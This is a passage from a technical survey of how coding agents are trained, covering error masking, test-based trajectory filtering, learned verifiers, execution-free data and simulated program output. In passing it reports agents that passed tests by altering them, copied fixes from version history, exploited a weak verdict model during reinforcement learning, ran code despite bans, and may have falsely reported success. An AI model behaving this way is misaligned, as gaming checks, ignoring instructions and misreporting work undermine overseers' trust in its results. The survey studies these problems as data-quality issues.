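Even a successful trajectory usually contains mistakes, and ordinary fine-tuning teaches the student to imitate them. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) masks these mistakes by searching the environment's output for error messages and setting the responsible step's weight in the training loss to zero. The step stays in the text, so the student still sees the error and learns from the correction that follows. Errors that arise from reproducing a bug or running tests are exempt, because running a failing test to confirm a fault is correct behavior.

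Tao and colleagues tested masking with and without a curriculum, in which the student starts with short trajectories and moves on to longer ones. Masking improved the results in all four comparisons.

| Training | 8-billion model | 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39.4% | 48.8% |
| Curriculum only | 40.2% | 50.4% |
| Masking only | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Both | 42.2% | 52.6% |

The masking added 2.0 to 3.0 points and the curriculum added 0.4 to 1.6. Both gains are small compared with the gain from the trajectories themselves, which had already raised the larger model's score from 23.2% to 48.8%.

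Slinko and colleagues identified mistakes differently and got more mixed results. They had Claude 4 Sonnet compare each step with the shortest correct path it could construct and label the harmful steps, which cost $660 for 5,000 trajectories. The student scored 30.9% when trained on successful trajectories alone, and 32.2% when they added failed trajectories with the harmful steps masked. Its score fell to 29.4% when they also masked harmful steps in the successful trajectories.

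The quality of the labels may explain why masking successful trajectories helped in one project and hurt in the other. An error message is a fairly reliable sign that a command was wrong. Claude's judgment was much less reliable. On 444 steps that people had labelled, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. It marked about 4% of the steps in successful trajectories as harmful, and some of these masked steps may have been useful detours.

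SWE-Lego's data shows the same bias toward easy tasks on a larger scale. Tao and colleagues combined 18,409 tasks from real pull requests with 13,710 that they made by planting bugs in working code. The real tasks were 57% of the total but supplied only 36% of the 14,110 successful trajectories. The planted bugs are simpler: their reference patches average 19 lines, compared with 138 for the real tasks.

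Tao and colleagues did not treat every passing attempt as a good example either, since some had passed by altering the tests. The smaller model's score rose from 40.4% to 41.0% after they removed about 500 low-quality successes, and then to 42.2% after they added 4,000 failed attempts that had found the right files. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the paper gives no margins of error.

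Their teacher also cheated by reading the project's version history, which sometimes included the developers' later fix. The tests can't detect this, because the resulting patch is correct. A student that imitates such a trajectory learns to look up the answer. Tao and colleagues therefore removed the later history from the real tasks and the entire history from the artificial ones before collecting trajectories. The same trick works on older copies of SWE-bench Verified. Their larger model scored 57.6% when the history was available and 52.6% when it was not.

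The student's failures changed as training went on. Early on, the most common failure was not reproducing the reported bug, at 39% of unsolved tasks. After the first pass through the data, this problem disappeared and running out of turns became common, at 35%. Later, the student mostly failed because it edited the wrong place or wrote an incorrect fix. This suggests that the student first learns a working routine from the trajectories, and that its programming improves more slowly.

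### Choosing among attempts with a learned verifier

Making several attempts also helps after training, when an agent faces a new issue, but there are then no hidden tests to pick the best patch. Pan and colleagues trained a second model to pick it. Given the issue and the whole trajectory of an attempt, this model predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the attempt succeeded. An attempt's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and the agent submits the attempt with the highest score.

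This learned verifier was trained on 1,318 successful trajectories and the same number of failures, all labelled by SWE-Gym's tests. Including the agent's own trajectories improved the verifier, although training the agent to imitate them had done harm. With eight attempts to choose from, a verifier trained only on the commercial models' trajectories levelled off at around 22% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on both kinds reached 27%. A verifier must recognize the mistakes that this particular agent makes, which differ from those of the commercial models.

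The best version of the verifier raised the agent's score from 20.6% with one attempt to 29.8% with eight and 32.0% with 16. At least one of the 16 attempts was right on 42.8% of tasks, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain. The 32.0% isn't comparable with another agent's single-attempt score because it required 16 attempts per issue.

Tao and colleagues got a similar benefit with stronger agents. Choosing among 16 attempts raised their 32-billion-parameter model from 52.6% to 58.8% and their 8-billion-parameter model from 42.2% to 49.6%. They also compared the yes-or-no verifier with one that outputs a numerical score, using the same base model and training data. The two did equally well with few attempts, but with 16 attempts the numerical verifier brought the smaller model to only 46.8%. Results from an older public numerical verifier got worse as the number of attempts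 grew, probably because each additional wrong patch is another one the verifier might score too highly.

Extra compute can be spent on longer attempts or on more of them. In experiments comparing the two, allowing more turns helped most at first, but the benefit levelled off at around 100 to 140 turns. An agent still stuck after that rarely recovered, and starting a new attempt was a better use of the time.

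## Whether training trajectories must pass the tests

Slinko and colleagues gained 2.4 points by discarding failed trajectories, even though this halved their training data. The argument for discarding them has three premises: passing the tests is a good sign that a solution is correct, a student learns more from a correct trajectory than from an incorrect one, and this advantage outweighs the loss of the discarded trajectories. There is evidence against all three, and the best-known challenge, Shen and colleagues' SERA, is to the second.

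### What a pass or a failure indicates

Some trajectories that pass the tests contain wrong patches, as Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym, and others reach the right result in a way that teaches little. *Meta-Task* (2026), a project that generates command-line tasks, used a language model to screen 5,004 trajectories that had passed their tests. The model rejected 1,783, including some that were very short and others in which the agent had taken a shortcut because code comments or files of expected output revealed too much. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 3.3 points higher when trained on the remaining 3,221 than on all 5,004.

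Failing the tests may be even weaker evidence that the work was wrong. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write tasks, environments and tests, and its teacher model passed about 40% of the tasks. Four language models then reviewed 300 of the failed trajectories, and by majority vote they judged that the agent had completed the task in 67.7% of them. If they were right, about 80% of all the teacher's attempts succeeded, twice as many as passed. The judges mostly agreed with each other, but they read the records without running anything, so they may have believed agents that wrongly reported success.

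Careful construction can make the tests more reliable. In *CLI-Universe*, Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) also generated their tests automatically, and checked the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents, such as compiling code or configuring a system. The official solutions passed the newly written tests on 91% of the tasks sampled. Test quality also affected the student, whose score in an experiment with 1,000 tasks fell from 26.7% to 22.8% when Hua and colleagues left out the criteria a model uses to review and improve each test.

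### How SERA replaces the tests

Shen and colleagues argue that a trajectory is valuable for the skills it demonstrates, such as interpreting an instruction, finding the relevant code and turning an intention into an edit. An attempt can show all of these and still end in a faulty patch. Their method therefore does without tests and has the same teacher make two attempts:

1. A program picks a function from a codebase and one of 51 types of bug, and tells the teacher that there is a bug of this type related to the function. Nobody has planted a bug. The prompt is deliberately vague, and the types include matters such as code clarity, so the teacher often reorganizes code or improves its documentation. The teacher then judges whether its change fits the prompt, and tries again with a different prompt if not. This happens in about 2% of cases.
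2. The teacher receives the record of this first attempt, along with a real pull request as a model, and writes a synthetic pull request that describes the change.
3. The teacher starts again from the original codebase with only this description, and tries to make the same change.
4. A program compares the two patches line by line.

The comparison gives a number between 0 and 1:

r = (changed lines that appear in both patches) / (changed lines in the first patch)

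Shen and colleagues call the second trajectory hard-verified if r is 1, soft-verified if it is between 0 and 1, and unverified if it is 0.

The paging bug shows that r doesn't test whether a patch is correct. Suppose the first attempt ends with the developer's fix, which deletes one line and adds another. A second attempt that uses `math.ceil` deletes the same line but adds a different one, so r is at most 0.5 although the patch is correct. If both attempts instead make the mistake of adding one to the old result, r is 1. A hard-verified trajectory has therefore only reproduced an earlier patch that nobody tested. The formula also doesn't count extra lines in the second patch, even if they break something else.

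In support of the measure, Shen and colleagues compared 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified and found that overlap with the reference patches correlated closely with the resolve rate. Because the comparison used averages over whole evaluations, it shows that better agents write patches closer to the developers', but not that overlap can separate one agent's good attempts from its bad ones. The reference patches there were also tested fixes, whereas SERA's are the teacher's own untested changes.

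SERA still uses environments. The teacher worked in containers holding 121 codebases, where it could run commands, and its first attempts include scripts for reproducing bugs and the output of those scripts. As in Ludwig and colleagues' SWE-Hero data, the only thing missing is a check of whether each solution passes the tests.

### What the SERA experiments show

To test whether stricter selection helps, Shen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on second attempts chosen with thresholds for r of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. They used up to 7,400 trajectories and three random seeds per condition. Scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by at most 2.9 points across thresholds and did not rise with stricter ones. Models trained on first attempts, which had no reference patch to match, did about as well.

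A Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the results and checks whether some groups rank higher than others, gave H(3) = 7.19 and p = .066. If the threshold made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large about 6.6% of the time. Shen and colleagues conclude that soft verification works as well as hard verification and that unverified data is comparable. The test does not establish this, because a p-value above the usual cutoff of .05 does not show that the groups are equal, and with only three runs per threshold the test could easily miss a real difference. The reported effect size of .52 is large and means that the threshold accounts for about half of the variation in the ranks.

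Shen and colleagues estimate that three seeds are too few to reliably detect differences below two or three points. Slinko and colleagues' gain from filtering was in that range, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. Still, the SERA results give no evidence that stricter selection is better. Shen and colleagues judged the unverified second attempts to be at least as good as the verified ones, and trained their best model on the unverified attempts.

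The experiment also doesn't compare passing trajectories with failing ones. A threshold of zero presumably lets in every attempt, correct or not, and nobody measured how many were wrong. The experiment shows that textual overlap is not a useful filter for this data, which could be because correctness matters little or because overlap measures it badly.

Shen and colleagues also compared SERA with datasets whose builders did run tests, using the same student and teachers. SWE-smith plants bugs in working code and uses the tests to check the fixes.

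| Dataset | Teacher | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 25.3% |
| SERA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 30.0% |
| BugPilot's base mixture | Claude 4 Sonnet | 5,819 | 49.9% |
| SERA | Claude 4 Sonnet | 5,319 | 48.5% |

For these comparisons, Shen and colleagues used only trajectories with r = 1. The results therefore suggest that a strict textual filter can replace tests, but they don't show how well training works without a filter. The tasks also differ, so the SERA data may have performed better than SWE-smith's because its instructions are more varied. The choice of student model matters too, since an older model of the same size reached 32.6% after training on 6,402 SWE-smith trajectories. The difference from BugPilot is too small to support a firm conclusion. BugPilot's data is not public, so Shen and colleagues had to rely on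 a published score with no margin of error.

### Conflicting results on terminal tasks

The evidence for requiring trajectories to pass tests is stronger for command-line tasks. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 32,325 container images from GitHub repositories and used a language model to write roughly a million tasks for them, each with code to check the result. The teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, attempted a task up to four times. This produced 50,733 verified trajectories, about one for every 20 tasks.

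Wu and colleagues then compared two ways of selecting training data. One set contained trajectories that had passed the executed checks, and the other contained trajectories that GPT-5.1 had judged successful without running anything. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 trajectories of each kind. Models trained on trajectories that had passed the checks did better at every dataset size, scoring 25%, 26%, 28% and 28% on Terminal-Bench 1.0. The advantage was clearest between 1,000 and 4,000 trajectories.

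This is evidence that the choice of trajectories matters even when their number is the same. But Wu and colleagues had no unfiltered set for comparison, so it is unclear whether either filter was better than none. A low success rate also makes it very hard for a judge to select mostly successful trajectories. Suppose that 5 attempts in 100 succeed, and that a judge accepts all 5 along with a tenth of the 95 failures. About two thirds of its selection would be failures. With a teacher that succeeds half the time, only 9% of the same judge's selection would be failures. The judged trajectories may have done badly because so many of them were failures, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about the harm from a smaller share.

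Other researchers did include unfiltered sets. Hua and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 trajectories and then on only the 6,000 that passed. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on their 2,300 passing trajectories, on a mixed set of the same size, and on all 5,700. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) covers agents that operate websites, with a language model judging success instead of tests. The table gives the scores, with the number of training trajectories in brackets.

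| Experiment | Benchmark | Successes only | Failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slinko and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 30.9% (5,000) | 28.5% (10,000) |
| Hua and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.4% (6,000) | 28.2% (10,000) |
| *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* | WebArena | 41.5% (2,322) | 37.0% (2,999) |
| Cheng and colleagues, 8-billion model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10.1% (2,300) | 12.4% (2,300) |
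| The same | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10.1% (2,300) | 15.7% (5,700) |
| Cheng and colleagues, 14-billion model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 15.7% (2,300) | 18.0% (2,300) |
| The same | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 15.7% (2,300) | 21.3% (5,700) |

In three of the four projects, filtering helped even though it left less data. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite, but their evidence is weak. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, and at equal dataset size each model solved just two more tasks when trained on the mixed data than on the filtered data. With the full mixed set, the advantage was five tasks, three of which can be attributed to its larger size. Hua and colleagues' difference of 5.2 points is between four and five tasks. This result is somewhat more reliable because they averaged four runs, but it is not conclusive either.

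Cheng and colleagues also trained their models to make the text of failed trajectories less probable, so that the models would avoid the same behavior. This gave the lowest scores, 9.0% and 14.6%. They explain that most steps in a failed trajectory are sensible, and that penalizing the whole trajectory discourages those steps too.

### What the filter throws away

Having less training data measurably lowers a model's score. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on 16,000 trajectories scored 46.6%, and one trained on 7,400 scored 44.0%. In that setting, a filter that discards about half the data would have to add roughly 2.6 points to make up for the loss. Slinko and colleagues' filter and Hua and colleagues' filter both more than made up for such a loss. A trainer who can run more attempts can also replace the discarded trajectories with new successes.

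However, as with SWE-Gym, the new successes will come mostly from easy tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that each agent's failed trajectories were longer than its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. This is partly because hard tasks lead to long trajectories whatever the outcome. Removing failures therefore changes which tasks the student practises on, as well as how often it imitates a mistake. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) adds that the discarded trajectories contain failed installations, version conflicts and dead ends, from which a student could learn to diagnose problems and recover.

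Training can include hard tasks without imitating failures. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), the teacher uses privileged information to produce trajectories, including for issues it would fail without help. Adding the trajectories for those issues improved the student's resolve rate by a further 8.0 points and made it cheaper to run. Wang and colleagues' hints worked in a similar way. Both results suggest that filtering does harm mainly by removing hard tasks, and that failed attempts at those tasks are a poor substitute for successful ones.

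Tests can also help a trainer choose tasks. *SWE-Master* sampled several attempts per task and dropped tasks on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. Its model resolved 57.8% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 54.2% when trained on a random sample of correct trajectories. Both training sets contained only correct trajectories, so the 3.6-point difference must come from the choice of tasks or from chance. The difference is larger than the gain Slinko and colleagues got from removing failed trajectories.

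### What might explain the disagreement

Cheng and colleagues and Hua and colleagues got opposite results on the same benchmark, most plausibly because wrong trajectories made up different shares of what they discarded. In Cheng and colleagues' data, 60% of trajectories failed the tests, but if their judges were right, most of those had done the task, and the filter removed more good examples than bad. Hua and colleagues had stricter tests, so the 4,000 trajectories they removed were probably wrong more often. This explanation is tentative because none of these projects trained students on equal numbers of passing and failing attempts at the same tasks.

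The teacher's strength also matters, because a strong teacher's failures may be nearly right, and it may matter more than filtering. Hua and colleagues trained the same student separately on 6,000 trajectories from each of three projects. It scored 33.4% with their own data and 18.0% with Wu and colleagues' data, all of which had passed executed checks. It scored 28.9% with data from *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026), although that collection includes many adapted mathematics and programming tasks that have no tests. Pi and colleagues' teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, is much better at terminal tasks than Wu and colleagues' teacher. Cheng and colleagues measured the former at 38.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the latter at 23.6%. The tasks also differed, so the teacher may not explain the whole gap. When Hua and colleagues changed only the teacher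 on their own tasks, using two strong models, the student's score changed by 2.2 points.

Shen and colleagues suggest that whether trajectories must pass the tests depends on the student's stage of training. A beginner may first need to learn to navigate a codebase and make edits, which it can learn from faulty trajectories, and may need correct code only later. They could not test this at their scale. Tao and colleagues' finding in SWE-Lego that the student picked up a working routine before its fixes improved fits the idea. Hua and colleagues' result does not, because their student started at 3.4% and still did better when trained without failed trajectories. In *3DCodeFactory* (2026), a study of agents that write code for 3D scenes, filtering by a quality rubric raised the score of a 9-billion-parameter student by 7.1 points and that of a stronger 27-billion-parameter student by 3.1. This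 also suggests that weaker students need clean data more, although the filter used a rubric instead of tests, and a model's size is not the same as its stage of training.

The kind of task probably matters too. Many different changes can satisfy SERA's vague prompts, and a patch that reorganizes code unexpectedly may still be a good example of editing. Terminal tasks often require one exact result, such as a file with the right contents, and an agent that misses it may have misunderstood the task.

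For some long tasks, the outcome alone is too crude a measure. The agents in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) have to train other language models, and they can get a good result despite bad habits such as using very little training data. Filtering their trajectories only by outcome gave a score of 26.13, compared with 30.66 for filtering only by behavior, and the paper recommends using both. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) goes further by having a language model decide which trajectories to keep. The model reads them in full, without access to the tests, and its instructions say that success or failure does not settle a trajectory's value for training.

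## Whether the code must run during training

SERA does not use a verdict on the finished patch, but its teacher could still run programs and read their output while it worked. Other researchers let their agent only read and edit files, so the student learns from trajectories in which the project's code never runs. If the student learns as well from these trajectories as from ordinary ones, trainers can skip the task-specific container, the most expensive of an environment's four layers, and use pull requests that are hard to install. One large collection offers 32,000 tasks with ready-made containers and more than 120,000 without (Li, 2026, *SWE ZERO 12M trajectories*).

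### SWE-Zero and SWE-Hero

Ludwig and colleagues at Nvidia ran the largest test of this idea on a strong student. Their teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, attempted each task three to five times in the OpenHands scaffold. The usual instructions take an agent through eight phases. Because the rules for SWE-Zero forbid running code, the team removed the three phases for running existing tests, writing a new test for the bug and verifying the fix.

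The teacher often tried anyway. To catch this, a filter parsed each shell command and checked the names of the programs it called against a list of permitted ones, such as `grep`, `cat` and `sed`. Any trajectory that called a program outside the list was discarded, which removed 35% of the rollouts.

A second filter removed trajectories that ran out of steps, changed nothing, edited a file that the official tests also change, or repeatedly misused the tools. Neither filter checked whether the patch was correct. About 600,000 of more than a million trajectories remained, and Ludwig and colleagues kept two per task. The resulting SWE-Zero dataset has 300,000 trajectories from 150,000 pull requests. Another 30,000 tasks had no trajectory that passed the filters.

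SWE-Hero consists of 13,200 trajectories that the same teacher generated in full containers, with one attempt per task and only the second filter applied. Most take 20 to 60 turns, compared with 10 to 30 for SWE-Zero, whose trajectories contain about 40% fewer tokens.

Ludwig and colleagues then fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on SWE-Zero and then on SWE-Hero. They also trained the largest on SWE-Hero alone. The table gives resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, with the trained models' scores averaged over three evaluations.

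| Model size | Untrained | SWE-Zero only | SWE-Hero only | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.0% | 46.8% | Not tested | 52.7% |
| 14 billion | 4.0% | 54.5% | Not tested | 60.8% |
| 32 billion | 6.2% | 57.5% | 55.7% | 62.2% |

A student model can evidently learn most of the skill that this benchmark measures from data that includes no test execution. The largest model scored above SERA's best result of 54.2% after training on the execution-free data alone. The 1.8-point gap between SWE-Zero and SWE-Hero is too small to rank the two datasets, but training on both worked better than training on either alone.

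The execution-free stage mattered even more on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests agents on 300 tasks in languages other than Python. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 30.8% after training on SWE-Hero alone and 44.1% after both stages, although every trajectory in both datasets came from Python projects. Ludwig and colleagues attribute the gain to the breadth of SWE-Zero. Another possibility is that SWE-Hero mostly teaches habits tied to Python's test tools, which are of little use in other languages.

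### What the comparison leaves open

SWE-Zero has about 23 times as many trajectories as SWE-Hero. By Li's count, the public release of SWE-Zero averages about 28,000 tokens per trajectory. If that is 40% less than the SWE-Hero average, SWE-Hero averages about 47,000, and SWE-Zero has roughly 14 times as many tokens in total. The near tie between the two could therefore mean that a trajectory with execution is worth many without it, or that both datasets were already so large that more data added little.

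The gain from the second stage is just as hard to interpret. SWE-Hero added real program output, but it also added 13,200 trajectories that were longer than those in the first stage. To isolate the effect of execution, Ludwig and colleagues would have needed a second stage of the same size, on the same tasks, in which the teacher could not run anything.

How to interpret the 57.5% also depends on whether the SWE-Zero models could run code during the evaluation. The paper describes them as execution-free agents but does not state outright whether they could. The model trained on both stages scores 57.7% when it cannot run code. If the 57.5% came from the same condition, the second stage taught the model to use program output but barely improved the patches it writes without that output.

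The student may also have benefited from execution through its teacher. Qwen3-Coder-480B's developers had already trained it to work as an agent, and the 35% of rollouts with forbidden commands show how readily it tries to run code. When it reasons that a change would break some case, it may be using what it learned from program output during its own training. SWE-Zero therefore shows that the student's own trajectories don't need execution, but not that a capable agent could be trained without execution at any stage.

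Li's dataset used a much weaker teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that generated 12.3 million execution-free trajectories, 100 for each of 122,908 pull requests. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on 100,000 of them rose from 0% to 5.3% on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while Ludwig and colleagues' smallest model scored 46.8% on the full benchmark. The teacher is not the only difference. Li's trajectories stop after 15 turns, most never submit a patch, and Li intended them for an earlier stage of training, before fine-tuning on better data. Still, the result shows that a very large number of execution-free trajectories is not enough by itself.

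A fair experiment would use only tasks that have containers. The same teacher would attempt each task with and without execution, and the same filter would apply to both sets of trajectories. Identical students would then train on the two sets, with equal numbers of trajectories in one comparison and equal numbers of tokens in another, because trajectories with execution are longer. Each student would be tested on the benchmark with and without code execution, to separate better reasoning from better use of feedback. The 13,500 container tasks that Ludwig and colleagues already had would be enough. The teacher's own training would still be hard to control for, because a teacher that had never learned from execution might be too weak to be useful.

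### What running code is worth at test time

If running code does little to help agents resolve new issues, models have less to learn from trajectories in which agents run code. Ludwig and colleagues report resolve rates for four models with and without execution.

| Model | Verified, without | Verified, with | Multilingual, without | Multilingual, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 69.5% | 80.2% | 57.2% | 74.1% |
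| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 56.9% | 71.3% | 50.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B (the teacher) | 59.4% | 69.6% | 44.3% | 54.7% |
| 32-billion student, both stages | 57.7% | 62.2% | 42.2% | 44.1% |

The first three models gained between 10 and 17 points from running code, while the student gained only 4.5 and 1.9. On the multilingual tasks, the 14-billion-parameter student did slightly worse with execution (37.5%) than without it (38.4%).

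The student trails its teacher by 1.7 points on Verified when neither can run code, and by 7.4 when both can. So the training passed on most of the teacher's ability to solve problems by reading, but much less of its ability to learn from program output. This could be because students need to see execution to use it well, and 13,200 examples were too few. But a smaller model may also be worse at handling long, messy output, whatever its training.

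*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller benefits in a controlled experiment. It kept each agent's scaffold the same and varied only its access to execution, using the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 of SWE-bench Verified. In the strictest condition, the instructions forbade running tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing.

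On the Verified tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, resolved 64% without execution and 67% with it. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2, resolved 73% without it and 75% with it. Over both sets of tasks, the two agents lost an average of 1.25 points without execution, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes ran code despite the ban, so Lin and colleagues repeated its Verified run with the commands for running code blocked, and it resolved 63%. Without execution, Claude Code used less than half as many tokens and took about half as long.

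The samples are small, so the results do not rule out a real benefit. A rough 95% margin, based on the number of tasks whose outcome changed between conditions, allows for a benefit on Verified of up to about 10 points for Claude Code and about 6 for Codex. The Codex results are therefore inconsistent with a gain as large as the one reported for MiniMax-M2.5.

Part of the disagreement may come from the set-ups. Lin and colleagues left a bare Python interpreter available for simple commands, which would be enough to discover the blank third page in a self-contained function like the one in the paging bug. SWE-Zero's rules forbid even this. The scaffold matters too: Ludwig and colleagues also list MiniMax-M2.5 at 75.8% with execution in a different scaffold, 4.4 points lower than the score in the table. The commercial models may also already have been familiar with some of the tasks. Claude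 Code wrote identical patches under the two conditions in 24% of cases, and Codex did so in 1%. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, but the models could still have been familiar with the bugs.

Lin and colleagues also looked at why running code helped so little. Among tasks that Claude Code failed both with and without execution, when it ran its own tests after its first edit, they passed at least once in 81% of cases. For Codex the figure was 100%. Running code reveals a mistake only if the agent chooses a test that exposes it. For example, an agent that adds one to the page count and then checks only seven orders gets the expected 3 pages and has no reason to look further.

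Program output can even hinder a model. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model from which Ludwig and colleagues built their largest student, without further training and with a context of 65,000 tokens. On 100 Verified tasks, it resolved 13% without execution, 14% with unlimited execution and 17% when its instructions limited it to one test run. With unlimited execution, test output filled the context, and the model produced a patch on only 56 tasks, compared with 76 under the one-run limit.

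### Predicting the output instead

Between running code and doing without it lies the option of having a language model guess what the code would print, as in SWE-World.

Sun and colleagues trained SWE-World's two models, one for command output and one for the verdict, on data from agents working in real containers on tasks from SWE-Gym and two similar collections. Each command that ran code produced an example pairing the situation with the true output, and each finished attempt produced a true test report. Failed attempts were as useful as successful ones because the container's output is accurate in both. The output model learned from 26,000 examples and the verdict model from 21,000, half of them passes and half failures.

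The models were also trained to reason before answering. A stronger model received each true result and wrote reasoning that led to it, as if it had not known the result. A judge model then removed any reasoning that gave the answer away. In a small experiment, this raised the verdict model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. It made little difference to the output model.

Sun and colleagues tested the predicted output by giving it to a fixed agent, MiniMax-M2.1, and checking its final patches with the real tests.

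| Source of command output | Resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Real container | 68.4% |
| SWE-World, 72-billion model | 60.2% |
| GLM-4.7, without special training | 59.4% |
| SWE-World, 32-billion model | 55.2% |

The agent lost 8.2 points with the best simulator and 13.2 with the smaller one. The experiment did not test the agent with no output. In Ludwig and colleagues' test, MiniMax-M2.5, a later version of the same model, lost 10.7 points when it could not run code. Predicted output may therefore be little better than none, although the two tests used different model versions and scaffolds.

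However, the simulator worked as well as real containers as a source of training data. Sun and colleagues collected 5,700 trajectories with each, using the same agents and prompts. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 52.2% after training on the simulated set and 51.4% after training on the real one, a difference well within chance. This comparison is fairer than SWE-Zero's because the two sets are the same size. It shows that the output a student sees in training need not come from real execution. We still don't know whether the student needs to see any output, again because no student learned from trajectories without it.

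The simulator let Sun and colleagues use another 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories without installing any of them. After reinforcement learning inside the simulator, the 32-billion-parameter student reached 55.0%. They report 68.2% when the verdict model picks the best of eight attempts, but that figure is a poor guide to practical use because the verdict model sees the reference patch and hidden tests, which don't exist for a new issue. Two verifiers that judge only the agent's trajectory reached 59.4% and 59.6%.

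### How a predicted result can mislead

The reference patch is also the most likely source of error in the predicted output. The simulator is instructed to compare the agent's changes with the reference patch and, if the two are equivalent, to give the output that the reference patch would produce. Suppose an agent tries to fix the paging bug by adding one, then tests the change with six orders. The real program returns 3, but a simulator given the correct line might return 2, the right answer. The agent would then have good reason to trust its faulty patch and would submit it. A student model trained on that trajectory would learn from output that the code does not produce.

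The same knowledge can also help the agent. Output biased toward the reference patch works as a hint, much like the hints Wang and colleagues gave their agents on failed tasks. This might explain why training on simulated trajectories worked as well as training on real ones, even though an agent was less successful when it worked with the simulator.

Sun and colleagues consider small errors in the simulator's output tolerable because the agent can keep exploring and correct itself. That is true of random errors, but if the simulator gives the wrong result for a patch, a second check uses the same model and the same information, so it may well repeat the mistake.

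Errors in the verdict are more serious, since one misread test turns a failure into a success. Of the attempts that the larger verdict model accepted, 22% failed the real tests, and it rejected 19% of all attempts that passed them. The model was right 77% of the time, and these figures imply that accepting every attempt would have been right about 55% of the time. In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn to exploit such errors, as happened with a weaker verdict model that did not reason before giving its verdict.

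*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a broader simulator, a model that predicts everything a Linux terminal displays, starting from a snapshot of a container. Sun and colleagues avoided predicting the output of file commands because a model might invent files, and listing the real ones takes almost no resources.

A simulator also goes out of date as the agent changes. In its discussion of simulated websites, the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a fixed collection of records misses behavior the agent develops later, and that fresh trajectories from the agent help keep the simulator up to date. For a coding agent, getting the true output for those trajectories requires running the code in real containers.

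## Reinforcement learning from test results and from substitutes for them

Rejection sampling fine-tuning uses test results only to choose which attempts a model imitates. In reinforcement learning, failed attempts also change the model, and the updated model then makes the next attempts. A fixed collection of trajectories can't support this cycle because it contains no attempts by the updated model. Tests usually score the new attempts, but some researchers have replaced the tests with a text comparison or a learned model, which would allow training on tasks without installing their code.

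### Comparing attempts at one task

Most of the agents discussed below learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The current model attempts one task several times, and the trainer scores every attempt. With tests, the score r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) defines as

A = (r − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

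A positive advantage makes the tokens that the model wrote in that attempt more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

Suppose a model attempts the paging bug eight times and passes twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

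GRPO also limits the size of each update. It divides a token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Training increases this product, but only while the ratio stays within a narrow range. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.27. Raising the probability of a token from a successful attempt by more than 27% therefore doesn't increase the product further, so one lucky attempt cannot change the model very much.

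The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all eight attempts open `paging.py`, for example, the net effect on that step is close to zero. If only the two passing attempts try six orders before submitting, that step becomes more probable. Cheng and colleagues got their worst results when they made failed trajectories less probable, because this also discouraged the sensible steps in them. GRPO reduces this problem because the passing attempts at the same task usually contain many of the same sensible steps.

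### Matching tasks to the model

When all eight attempts pass, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens when all eight fail. Such a group costs as much to run as any other, but the model learns nothing from it. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts is mixed, with at least one pass and one failure, is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

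| Chance of passing (p) | Groups of eight that are mixed | Attempts needed per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 104 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 24 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 8 |
| 0.95 | 34% | 24 |

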